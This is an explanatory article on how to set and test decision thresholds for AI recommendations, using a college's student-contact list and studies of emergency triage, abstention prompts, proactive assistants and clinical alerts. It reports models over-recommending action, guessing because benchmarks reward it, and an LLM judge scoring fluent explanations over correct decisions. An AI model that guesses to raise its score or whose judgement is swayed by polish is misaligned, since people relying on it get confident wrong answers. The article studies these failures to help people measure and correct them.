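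| Numerical bar | Recommend a call only if the chance that the student needs one is above 20%. |

A general instruction to recommend something only when it is "truly necessary" leaves the model to choose the threshold, which could be a 20% chance of need or an 80% chance. The model has to make the same choice when a question leaves out the downsides of each option.

A base rate is real information, and Bayes' rule gives the effect it should have. Suppose the model judges records as if a share *a* of students needed a call, when the true share is *b*. Its probability *p* for each student should become *p′*, where

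$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b/(1-b)}{a/(1-a)}.$$

If the model assumes that half of students need a call and the true share is 20%, its odds that a given student needs one should be cut to a quarter. A 60% chance then becomes 27%, and a 90% chance becomes 69%. In the college's invented results, 26% of the students marked "contact, 60%" needed contact, so a wrong base rate could explain nearly all of that error. Only 43% of those marked "contact, 90%" needed it, so something else must also be inflating that figure. If the model already assumes the right share, this correction would make its estimates too low.

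Criteria shift much of the judgement from the model to the staff, and a bad criterion produces bad decisions every time it applies. Examples can show the model how to treat awkward cases like Dana's, but they also imply a base rate. If nine out of ten examples end in "no contact", the model may treat calls as almost never necessary. A numerical bar sets the threshold explicitly, but it helps only if the model can estimate the probability and compare it with the number.

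### "Cautious" can mean doing more

In medicine, "be cautious" often means doing more rather than holding back. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (Williams, Miao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, both since replaced, on doctors' notes from real visits to an emergency department in San Francisco. The models decided whether each patient should be admitted to hospital, have a scan or X-ray, or receive antibiotics. The study counted an answer as correct if it matched what the hospital had done.

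The researchers called both models "overly cautious" because they recommended too much. In a sample of 1,000 visits, the hospital had admitted 238 patients. GPT-4-turbo missed one of them but also recommended admitting 568 of the other 762. A junior doctor who read the same notes recommended 79 unneeded admissions and missed 87 needed ones. *A Practical Guide to the Utilization of ChatGPT in the Emergency Department*, a review of such research, also uses "caution" to mean catching nearly every need while raising many false alarms.

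An instruction to hold back should name the action to withhold, because a general call for caution can be ambiguous. An adviser who writes "be cautious with this student" could mean "don't bother her" or "don't let her slip through". In a second prompt, Williams and colleagues asked the model to suggest admission, a scan or antibiotics only "if absolutely required". The table shows GPT-4-turbo's errors on 1,000 visits for each decision.

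| Decision | Unneeded, plain prompt | Unneeded, with the plea | Missed, plain prompt | Missed, with the plea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 568 | 447 | 1 | 5 |
| Scan or X-ray | 188 | 128 | 68 | 127 |
| Antibiotics | 117 | 92 | 66 | 77 |

With the instruction to hold back, the model recommended fewer unneeded interventions but missed more needed ones in all three cases. Accuracy alone is not enough to judge whether that was a good trade. For scans and X-rays, it was 74% with both prompts, even though the number of needed interventions the model missed almost doubled.

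### How costly a missed need has to be

Which prompt is better depends on how much harm each of the two errors does. Suppose the college tries a plain prompt and a cautious one on 1,000 old cases, 300 of which needed contact.

| Prompt | Unneeded interventions | Missed needs | Share of decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 415 | 15 | 57% |
| Cautious | 10 | 90 | 90% |

The cautious prompt avoids 405 unneeded interventions and adds 75 missed needs. It therefore costs less only if

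$$75\,M<405\,C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{M}{C}<\frac{405}{75}=5.4.$$

With the college's usual costs (*C* = 1, *M* = 4), the plain prompt costs 475 and the cautious one 370. If a missed need is ten times as bad as an unneeded call, the plain prompt costs 565 and the cautious one 910, so the plain prompt is the better choice even though it is right only 57% of the time. Calling all 1,000 students would then cost 700, which is also less than the cautious prompt.

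The break-even ratio of 5.4 corresponds to a decision threshold of 1/6.4, or about 0.16. Between these two prompts, a college should choose the cautious one if its threshold is higher than that and the plain one if it is lower.

The same calculation gives three very different answers for a one-sentence instruction in the emergency department. For admissions, the instruction avoided 121 unneeded ones and added four missed ones, so it was worth using unless a missed admission was more than 30 times as bad as an unneeded one. That ratio is based on only four additional missed admissions, but Williams and colleagues' larger sample of 10,000 visits gives a ratio of about 33 after adjusting for the usual share of admissions.

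For antibiotics, the break-even ratio was 2.3. For scans and X-rays it was only 1.0, because with the plea the model missed 59 more that were needed and avoided 60 that weren't. Missing a scan that a patient needs is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary one, so the plea probably made those decisions worse. However, the hospital's own decisions may not have been right, so some of the "missed" scans may have been unnecessary.

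A break-even ratio can also show that accuracy is the wrong basis for comparing a model with a person. On admissions, the junior doctor was right 83% of the time, while GPT-4-turbo with the plea was right 55% of the time. But the doctor missed 82 more needed admissions than the model and recommended 368 fewer unneeded ones, which gives a break-even ratio of 4.5. A hospital that considered a missed admission ten times as bad as an unneeded one would have done better to follow the model.

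### A plea that made no difference

Asking a model to hold back can also have no effect. Teo and colleagues, who had models tutor a simulated student, tested two such requests on GPT-5.2 in debugging problems. The first was "Only intervene if truly necessary." The second told the model that its goal was to help the student reason independently and learn, and that it should step in only when absolutely necessary, with a message that guides the student.

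GPT-5.2 still stepped in on every problem with either instruction to hold back, nearly always after the first piece of text. The instructions also made little difference when the model saw the whole attempt and its result before deciding. In that case, it stepped in on 53% of problems with the original prompt, 49% with the short instruction and 51% with the longer one.

One possible reason is that every debugging problem starts with broken code, so a model could decide every time that help is necessary. The prompt also required a "yes" or "no" with no explanation. In the diary test described earlier, DeepSeek-V3.2 made fewer errors of both kinds when the prompt required it to reason about whether a response was necessary. Asking for that reasoning may help more than asking the model to hold back.

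The test can't show that pleas never work, because it covered one model and one subject. It was also poorly suited to detecting a small effect. If GPT-5.2 was strongly inclined to step in, the plea could have weakened that inclination without changing any decisions. A test on Gemini 3 Flash, which interrupted less consistently, would have been more sensitive.

### A base rate, criteria and examples together

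A more detailed instruction had a much larger effect in a study of student advising, a problem close to the college's own. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, Atkinson (2026) used records of 800 students from the Open University, a British distance-learning university, at four points in their courses. GPT-4o recommended a tutor call, a reminder, extra course material, a lighter load or no action.

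The reference standard was a fixed rule that prescribed no action for students who went on to pass, had scored at least 60 and had handed in work no more than three days late. Among the rest, it prescribed a tutor call for anyone who had scored below 40, and further conditions covered the other actions. The rule used each student's final result, which GPT-4o didn't see.

After seeing how often GPT-4o recommended action with the plain prompt, Atkinson wrote a cautious one. It stated that most students don't need an intervention, gave criteria for each action and included at least two examples of students who needed nothing. Atkinson also lowered the temperature, which controls how random the model's replies are, from 0.7 to 0.1. In the table, "excess" is the percentage of students for whom GPT-4o recommended action minus the percentage who qualified for action under the rule. A negative figure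 means GPT-4o recommended action for too few students.

| Day of course | Excess, plain prompt | Excess, cautious prompt | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | +26.8 | −6.7 | 65.4% | 92.6% |
| 28 | −9.0 | −1.6 | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| 56 | +28.2 | −5.6 | 67.2% | 87.8% |
| 112 | +27.5 | −5.8 | 63.4% | 87.6% |

Atkinson concludes that the cautious prompt "inverted the bias rather than eliminating it", and that only training on labelled decisions gives stable results. The table supports a more favourable reading. With the plain prompt, the model recommended action for too many students, by an average of 18.4 percentage points. With the cautious prompt, it recommended action for too few, by an average of 4.9 points, and average accuracy rose from 65% to 90%. On day 28 the model was already recommending action for too few students with the plain prompt,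 and the cautious prompt reduced that error rather than reversing it.

Atkinson's preferred alternative is a small model trained on decisions made by the reference rule. Its overall accuracy was 93.6%, and its average excess was 2.6 points. That is better than the cautious prompt, but not by much given that the small model was trained on the same rule used to score it. On day 28, its excess was 8.7 points and its accuracy was 88.0%. Both were worse than the cautious prompt's results, although the two were scored on different groups of students.

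Atkinson also argues that a prompt tuned for one model may need rewriting for the next. That is a fair objection, but having to test prompts repeatedly doesn't mean that prompting failed.

There are other reasons to be careful with this study. Atkinson, its only author, runs Verificate, the company developing the alternative system, and discloses this in the paper. The cautious prompt changed several things at once, so nobody can tell whether the base rate, the criteria, the examples or the temperature had the most effect. Atkinson also wrote that prompt knowing how the plain one had failed. If its criteria resembled the reference rule, they gave GPT-4o part of the rule used to score its answers. The rule is only a proxy for need, since nobody checked it against advisers' judgement or asked whether a call would have helped.

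Some of the paper's figures also contradict each other. In one version of the system, GPT-4o received each student's record as a list of numbers. For day 56, the main table gives this version's accuracy as 89.8%, but the text gives 51.9%. Only the lower figure is possible, because GPT-4o recommended action for 73.5% of students and the rule recommended it for 29.9%, so at least 43.6% of GPT-4o's decisions were wrong.

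The tables disagree most on day 14, when the share of students for whom the rule prescribed action is 10.3% in one and 93.0% in the other. The plain prompt's excess of 26.8 points is possible only with the lower share, but the cautious prompt's result uses the higher one, so the two results aren't comparable. On the other days the tables differ by 4 to 6 points, perhaps because the cautious prompt's table counts only tutor calls. Without day 14, the average error still shrinks from 15.6 points too high to 4.3 points too low with the cautious prompt, and accuracy still rises from 65% to 90%.

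If the 93.0% is right, nearly all students needed something on day 14, but the cautious prompt said that most needed nothing. GPT-4o still recommended action for 86.3% of the students, which would suggest that it relied more on the criteria than on the stated base rate.

To choose between the prompts, the college needs separate counts of unneeded interventions and missed needs. The excess and the accuracy wouldn't be enough, even if both were exact. The excess is unneeded interventions minus missed needs, so the two kinds of error can cancel out. On day 28, the plain prompt was only 9 points short but got 35% of students wrong. Even if the day 56 figures are accurate, the break-even ratio between the two prompts could be anywhere from 2.8 to 9.2, so either prompt could be better at the college's ratio of 4.

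### A judge that scores the writing

Developers often use one language model to grade another's replies because it is faster than collecting outcomes. Atkinson tested whether such a judge would detect that a system recommended too much. The judge scored whether each recommended action was appropriate for the student and whether the reasoning was usable.

The judge's scores largely did not reflect accuracy. A version of GPT-4o that could query a student database scored 0.818 and the plain prompt scored 0.743, although the database version was less accurate on all four days. Clearer evidence comes from two versions of Atkinson's own system, which made identical decisions and differed only in which language model wrote the explanations. The judge gave them 0.849 and 0.918, so at least part of the score must have been for the writing.

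The judge did prefer the cautious prompt to the plain one, which agrees with the reference rule. Atkinson also attributes this preference to better prose, though the comparison can't separate the effect of the prose from that of the decisions. The study tested only one kind of judge, and some systems' scores again differ between the text and the tables.

This is still a good reason not to let a judge choose between the college's prompts. It might score a fluent paragraph about why Dana needs a call higher than a brief "No contact: her marks are steady." A judge could be useful for a narrower job, such as checking whether each fact in the paragraph appears in her record.

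### Why models rarely hold back on their own

Models may fail to hold back partly because of how developers test them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a student taking an exam where a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

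Four researchers examined ten popular tests of language models. Nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The other one, WildBench, gave partial credit at most. A developer who wants high scores therefore has a reason to train a model that guesses. OpenAI, where three of the researchers work, says in its summary *Why language models hallucinate* that false answers aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

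Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence target in the question itself, by instructing the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer scores one point, "I don't know" scores zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If λ is this penalty, *t* equals the cut-off λ/(1+λ) from the first section, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" exactly when the probability of being right is above *t*. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. For 0.75 the penalty should be 3, although the paper prints 2.

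Stating the target makes the test fair, since a model can't match its caution to a hidden penalty. It also lets researchers ask the same questions with different targets and check whether, as the target rises, the model answers fewer of them and gets a larger share of those right. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and it doesn't require the model to state a percentage.

The argument explains guessing better than it explains unneeded calls. In the college's question, "contact" and "no contact" can each be right or wrong, so right-or-wrong marking discourages only "can't decide". Atkinson suggests another cause for the preference for action: models learn from writing about education in which someone is nearly always helping. That seems plausible, but the study didn't test it.

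### Whether models follow a number

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether a model follows a confidence target in its prompt. Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Moon prompted each model to abstain if its probability of being right was below a stated threshold, and in some runs added an instruction to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of 500 factual questions on which the models abstained.

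| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Naming the reply "I abstain" had a very large effect, but changing the threshold had almost none. Without the added line, the models abstained slightly less often as the threshold rose. They also gave inconsistent decisions on 1% to 40% of the questions, depending on the model, such as abstaining at one threshold and then answering the same question at a stricter one.

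Small changes in wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 75%, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A sentence that allowed abstention without giving a threshold produced a rate of 55%.

These models had reason to abstain often, because they got only 35% to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer. But a model that abstains on 93% of questions at a threshold of 50% withholds many answers worth giving. The models' poor estimates of whether their answers are right don't fully explain the result either. In a separate test, Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, and the threshold still barely affected whether they gave it.

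Larger models seem to respond to the threshold, though not accurately. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a later version of their argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). According to Moon, they tested four leading models, which abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored lower than they would have by never answering. Moon also cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

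An instruction that works for one model can fail for another. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to answer a multiple-choice question, or to ask a more capable model for help if their confidence was below a stated threshold. The wording used for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which asked for help less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma asked for help more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%, where it should nearly always ask. Rewording the instruction can therefore make Gemma ask for help, though this result doesn't show whether it asks on the right questions.

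Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, asked three models factual questions, often about obscure subjects, and told them to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29%, and Llama 3 8B 0.2%. After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess, which showed whether the withheld answer was right. GPT-5 mini had withheld 88% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its right ones. Gemini had withheld 47% of its wrong answers and 16% of its right ones.

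Zong and colleagues then tried a fuller prompt. They asked the model for a confidence figure, listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and told it that it would score +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". Under this scoring, a model should answer only if it is more than 70% sure. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions, and its abstentions separated wrong answers from right ones better than with the simpler prompt.

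The fuller prompt helped GPT-5 mini choose which answers to withhold, but the model still answered too often for the payoffs in the prompt. Of the answers it gave, 35.5% were wrong, which works out at 0.34 points a question. It would have earned 0.4 by always saying "I don't know" and about 0.45 with the simple plea.

The college can check whether its model follows a number by running the same past records twice, with bars of 20% and 80%. If the model recommends contact for nearly the same students both times, the number isn't affecting its decisions, even if the list looks sensible. The staff should keep every other word the same, including the list of permitted replies, because Moon's results show how much those words can matter.

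### An instruction for the college

The evidence is thin, but it favours telling the model something specific about students over asking it for restraint. The staff could add this to the question about Dana:

> About 20% of first-year students need a call at this point in the term. Recommend "no contact" unless the record shows a failed module, a missed assessment with no explanation, or a sign that the student is thinking of leaving. Lower attendance is not enough if marks and coursework are steady.

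Five past records could follow, with one "contact" and four "no contact" decisions to match the base rate. At least one of the four should look worrying at first, as Dana's does.

With the sentence about attendance, the model should recommend no contact for Dana, but it would also miss some students who need a call. Last year, six of the 60 students with steady marks and a similar fall in attendance needed contact. If the model would otherwise have recommended calls to all 60, the sentence prevents 54 unneeded calls but misses six students who needed one. This is a good trade if missing a student is less than nine times as bad as making an unneeded call. The college treats it as four times as bad, so the sentence is worth including.

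The staff can test the other parts the same way, starting with the plain prompt and adding the base rate, then the criteria, then the examples, without changing the temperature. After each addition, they count the unneeded interventions and missed needs in records they didn't use to write the criteria. They can remove a part that changes neither count. If a part increases missed needs, they can use the break-even ratio to judge whether the calls it avoids are worth it.

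They also need to repeat the test whenever the model or the costs change. If *C* rises because appointments are scarce, a stricter prompt may become the better choice. If the model responds poorly to a numerical threshold, the staff can't just raise it from 20% to 30%. They have to rewrite the criteria and run the old records again to measure the new wording's effect.

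## Applying the threshold outside the model

If the model only estimated how likely each student is to need a call, the staff wouldn't need to rewrite their criteria whenever the threshold changed. A few lines of code, or a person with a list, could compare each estimate with the threshold. Using last year's corrected figures (43% for "contact, 90%", 26% for "contact, 60%" and about 5% for the rest), the code would list all 525 students marked "contact" at a threshold of 0.2, but only the 235 marked "contact, 90%" at 0.3.

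The staff can also work out in advance whether the shorter list is better. A threshold of 30% means that a missed need is 2.3 times as bad as an unneeded call, so phoning 235 students gives a total loss of 368, compared with 408 for phoning 525. But the list can only change in jumps because the model gives just four different replies. Every threshold between 6% and 25% produces the same 525 calls. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to train models to give more finely graded confidence figures. The training rewards such figures directly. It also finds the cut-off that keeps errors within a chosen limit and rewards figures that fall on the correct side of it.

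### Penalties that barely changed the answers

Applying the threshold outside the model is worthwhile only if the model applies it badly. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues tested this with a method called RiskEval. They gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). A right answer scored 1, abstaining scored 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ ranging from 0.1 to 100. A model should therefore have answered only when its probability of being right exceeded λ/(1+λ), a threshold between 9% and 99% depending on the penalty. The prompt stated the penalty and left the model to work out the threshold.

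The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, as it should, because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Adding a second prompt with instructions to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if it was too low, made almost no difference.

The researchers then used code to apply the rule to the confidence figures the models had given. Suppose a model is 88% confident and the penalty for a wrong answer is 10. The threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, so the code withholds the answer. Answering would have an expected score of 0.88 − 0.12 × 10 = −0.32, below the 0 for abstaining.

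The table shows average scores at penalties of 10 or more, divided by 1 + λ so that the largest penalties don't dominate. Never answering would score 0.

| Test and model | Model decides | Code decides | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | 0.58 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | 0.50 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | 0.48 |
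| GPQA Diamond, GPT-5-mini | −0.181 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| GPQA Diamond, Gemini 3 Flash | −0.063 | 0.007 | 0.07 |

The rule removed most of the losses on the hard test, but all ten models still scored below zero, so never answering would have scored higher. The cause is overconfidence. If a model states 95% confidence but is right half the time, the code still lets its answers through at a penalty of 10, and they lose 4.5 points each on average. Calibration error on this test ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero because its stated confidence averaged only 51%, so the code probably withheld nearly all its answers. On GPQA Diamond, where stated confidence was much better calibrated, the rule brought the two models in the table slightly above zero.

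The rule can also hurt results when a model is underconfident. On GSM8K, it lowered GPT-5-nano's score from 0.434 to 0.425, averaged over all penalties, by withholding answers that were mostly right. College staff who use this method should first rescale the confidence figures, as described earlier.

The request for the model's "best answer" in the experiment's prompt may have discouraged abstaining. This is plausible because Moon found that a line naming "I abstain" greatly increased abstention. But the wording was the same at every penalty, so it doesn't easily explain why the models ignored the size of the penalty.

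Other evidence suggests that some models do use their confidence, though imperfectly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* fitted a curve to Gemma 3 27B's decisions and found that a one-point rise in confidence offset only 0.66 points of the stated threshold, which made the model somewhat too cautious. Kumaran found that GPT-4o abstained after 85% of its wrong answers to a set of factual questions, but also after 65% of its right ones. Moon reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) found that leading models declined more questions as penalties rose. Those models chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

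A small test on a newer model had results similar to RiskEval's. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to pick the legal holding, or ruling, that fitted a passage, and to abstain if none did. When no option was correct, the model still picked one 60% of the time, with average confidence of 91%. Withholding every answer below 90% confidence removed many of these wrong answers, but the researchers needed labelled cases to find that cut-off.

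### How many old cases the code needs

Moon also compared the prompt that named "I abstain" with code that applied the threshold to P(True), rescaled to match past results. The comparison used the same 12 small models and 500 factual questions. The table gives the averages.

| Threshold | Answered with the prompt | Share right | Answered with the code | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
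| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

When code applies the threshold, raising it never increases the number of answers. Applying the threshold in code scored clearly better than stating it in the prompt at 50%, mainly because the code let more answers through. At 75%, there was no clear difference.

These results come from rescaling and testing on questions from the same two collections. When Moon rescaled the figures on general trivia and applied the rescaling to questions that included many obscure subjects, the code did worse at the 75% threshold than if it had never answered. Transferring the rescaling in the other direction made the code too cautious, but the results were less bad. A college that uses last year's results for a new kind of student could also do worse than never answering, and the code would give no warning.

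Moon also varied the number of labelled questions used for rescaling with one of the models. Never answering would score 0. At a threshold of 75%, the model scored −0.887 without rescaling, −0.042 with 100 questions, +0.023 with 200 and +0.036 with all 2,540. A few hundred old records may therefore be enough for the college, although rescaling could take more student records than factual questions.

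Training the same model to follow thresholds worked less well. After training on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%, it answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at the more lenient 30%. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at a 75% threshold from 1% to over 93%. However, a second model did better at thresholds it hadn't been trained on. Moon also cites work in which models, each trained for a single penalty, beat an external threshold when penalties were high. With that approach, though, a college that changes its threshold during the term would need a new model each time.

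### Gates for assistants that speak unasked

An assistant that watches someone work has to decide at every moment whether to speak. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, separate this decision from the writing of the message. Their model estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that the user would accept an offer. A separate gate allows the offer only if

$$p_{\text{accept}}\ge\frac{C}{C+p_{\text{need}}\,M}.$$

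With *C* = 1 and *M* = 4, the threshold for making an offer is a 22% chance of acceptance if the chance of need is 90%, and 71% if the chance of need is 10%. The model reasons at greater length before deciding when the estimated chance of acceptance is within 10 percentage points of the threshold, which happened in about 11% of cases. The rule assigns no penalty to an offer that the user accepts, even if the user didn't need it.

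The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,800 examples from a larger one, DeepSeek-R1, and tested it on 233 recorded moments from coding, writing and daily life. Three language models, including DeepSeek-R1, judged the offers by vote. They accepted 77% of the new model's offers, 72% of DeepSeek-R1's and about 50% of those from an earlier model trained for the same job. Human judges also preferred the new model to DeepSeek-R1, by 74% to 70%.

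Fu and colleagues present this as a reduction in false alarms, but their "false-alarm rate" is the share of offers that were unwanted, which can fall even if the assistant never stays silent. The published percentages match 178 accepted offers, 53 unwanted ones, two missed needs and no moments of correct silence. The assistant's offers were better, but on those counts it spoke at 231 of the 233 moments.

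A separate test of different cost settings gives a more favourable result, and its figures imply offers at about two-thirds of moments. Even there, raising the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss almost fivefold reduced that share only from 67% to 64%. An appendix gives a different formula for the threshold, described as the default in the code, and according to a footnote, all the reported results use it. Under this formula, the threshold rises as need becomes more likely, which is the opposite of how the method is meant to work.

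The paper's most useful finding for the college comes from a version without the special training, whose probabilities were poorly calibrated. A fixed bar of 50% caught 92% of needs, while the bar that varied with need caught 72% and one that depended only on the costs caught 39%. The fixed bar also had the highest share of wanted offers. Fu and colleagues attribute these results to the poor calibration, but the reversed formula may also have contributed. Before relying on a bar calculated from costs, the college should compare it with a simple fixed one on old records.

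Another option is to leave the language model out of the decision. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, built a gate that represents a user's activity as a network. Each event, such as an edit or a web search, links to the files, programs and pages it involves. The gate estimates the probability that the user needs help after the latest event and ranks the relevant files and pages. A language model writes a suggestion only if that probability is at least 50%.

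The gate has 1.16 million trainable parameters, plus a fixed text encoder with another 109 million, and takes 11 milliseconds per event. It ranked events that required help above other events with an area under the ROC curve of 0.738. The best of three language models doing the same job reached 0.668 and took 40 milliseconds. Putting the gate in front of 14 language models improved the suggestions of all 14, raising F1 by an average of 16.7 points. F1 combines the share of needs caught with the share of suggestions that were wanted.

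Little of that gain seems to come from better timing. F1 fell by only 3.2 points when Liu and colleagues let the language models respond at every event and changed nothing else, but by 8.6 points when they replaced the ranked files and pages with random ones. The gate's probabilities were also poorly calibrated, with an error of 0.33, so a college would have to rescale them before comparing them with a threshold derived from costs.

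Regardless of these scores, an organisation with a separate gate could replace the model that writes the messages and keep the same threshold, because 50% worked for all 14 language models.

The two systems' gains should not be compared. Both papers used the same collection of recorded activity, but before any improvements, the share of Qwen3-8B's offers that were wanted was 73% in one and 15% in the other. The papers used different prompts and judges, which evidently affect that share more than either gate does.

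### Graded alerts in Kenyan clinics

Both gates control whether a system speaks, but a system can also vary how forcefully it interrupts. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies a tool used at Penda Health, a group of clinics in Nairobi. As a clinician fills in a patient's record, GPT-4o checks each part and returns a colour. Green shows a tick, yellow shows a bell that the clinician can ignore, and red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Penda reserves red for problems that could seriously harm the patient.

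Penda's staff defined these colours in the prompt with examples of each, not with a numerical threshold. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, trigger a red alert because a clinician can't make a sound diagnosis without them. In early testing, gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts, often reasonably, but there were too many for clinicians to act on, so the staff made the prompt more lenient. They could test the prompt on a real system with real users, which is much better than relying on an untested conservative instruction.

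The study covered 39,849 visits, and a random half of the clinicians used the tool. Independent doctors, who didn't know which group a visit came from, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. How often they found an error also varied with the colour of the last check, as the table shows.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
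| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |

Red checks were associated with more errors for diagnosis and treatment, but not for tests. Doctors found no serious error in more than half of the diagnoses that ended on red, and found one in a third of the treatments that ended on green. Some of this mismatch comes from inconsistency in the doctors' judgments, since pairs of doctors agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and employed several of the researchers.

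*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of patient outcomes in the same clinics, which followed 9,691 patients in 2025. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated 23% lower odds of failure with the tool, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in failures, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. One of the researchers told NPR, which produced the story, that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. The tool probably improves clinicians' decisions, but it is not yet known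 whether it improves patients' health.

### When a human reviewer helps

At Penda, the clinician always makes the final decision, which can prevent mistakes the model would make, because the clinician can see the patient. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

The trial suggests the opposite failure, not following good advice, is more common. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's choice about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Clinicians may have had reasons they didn't write down, and appropriate advice isn't always worth an interruption. A clinician quoted in the NPR story on Michigan Public's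 site found the recommendations helpful about half the time, though seldom wrong.

Reviewers also have limited time, so it matters which cases they see. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested six open models on content moderation. When each model decided only the half of the cases it was most confident about, the error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for the best model and from 46.4% to 33.2% for the worst. Sending the other half to people would therefore work well with the best model, but with the worst, about a third of the unreviewed decisions would still be wrong.

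The college could have an adviser read the records of the 290 students marked "contact, 60%" before anyone phones them. Of these students, 75 need a call and 215 don't. Suppose an unneeded call counts as a loss of 1, a missed need as 4 and reading a record as 0.1. If the adviser removes 129 students who don't need a call and 15 who do, the review prevents a loss of 129 but adds 60 for the missed needs and 29 for the reading, so the college's total loss falls by 40. If the adviser approves every name, the total rises by 29. If the adviser removes 60% of the names at random, it rises by 80 on average.

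The college should measure whether its reviewers improve the list. The adviser could write down a decision before seeing the model's, to avoid simply approving it. The adviser should also see some students whom the code left off the list, because someone who reviews only recommended calls can't find the students who needed a call but were missed.

### Checking the threshold in use

Penda's managers mainly tracked the share of visits in which the last check was still red. The system also ran silently for clinicians without the tool, in what Penda calls shadow mode, so managers could compare the two groups. At first their shares were almost the same, at 35–40%, so the alerts were changing little. Some clinicians weren't seeing the alerts, and slow software delivered some alerts too late. After Penda fixed these faults, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues, the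 share fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it.

That figure measures whether clinicians satisfy the model's checks, not whether they make good decisions. A clinician can sometimes clear a red alert by writing a fuller note. This may be why treatment errors fell 22% by GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits but only 13% by the doctors' ratings. Penda also let clinicians rate the alerts, and the share of thumbs-down ratings fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7%. But clinicians rated only one response in eight, so alerts they had stopped reading wouldn't show up in the ratings.

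The college needs at least three checks. The first is to count the students on the list each week. If the count rises from 525 to 700 without a change in the intake, someone has probably changed the model, the prompt or the records. This check is free and doesn't require data on student outcomes.

The second is how many of the calls were needed, which the adviser can record after each call. The staff should compare the results for each group separately with the 43% and 26% used to set the threshold. If only 15% of the "contact, 60%" group now need a call, that group has fallen below the threshold of 0.2, and the code should stop listing it.

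The third check covers students below the threshold. Last year, 25 of those 475 students, or about 5%, needed a call. A sample of 50 would include two or three such students at that rate and about five if the rate doubled, a difference that could easily be chance. A sample of 200 would include about 11 at the old rate and 21 at the doubled rate, a difference the staff could act on. They can collect the larger sample over several weeks.

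Small errors in the probabilities don't need immediate correction. When Fu and colleagues deliberately distorted their model's estimates by moderate amounts, 4% to 18% of decisions changed and overall performance stayed about the same. With extreme distortions, around 70% of decisions changed, and the assistant either missed most needs or made many more unwanted offers.

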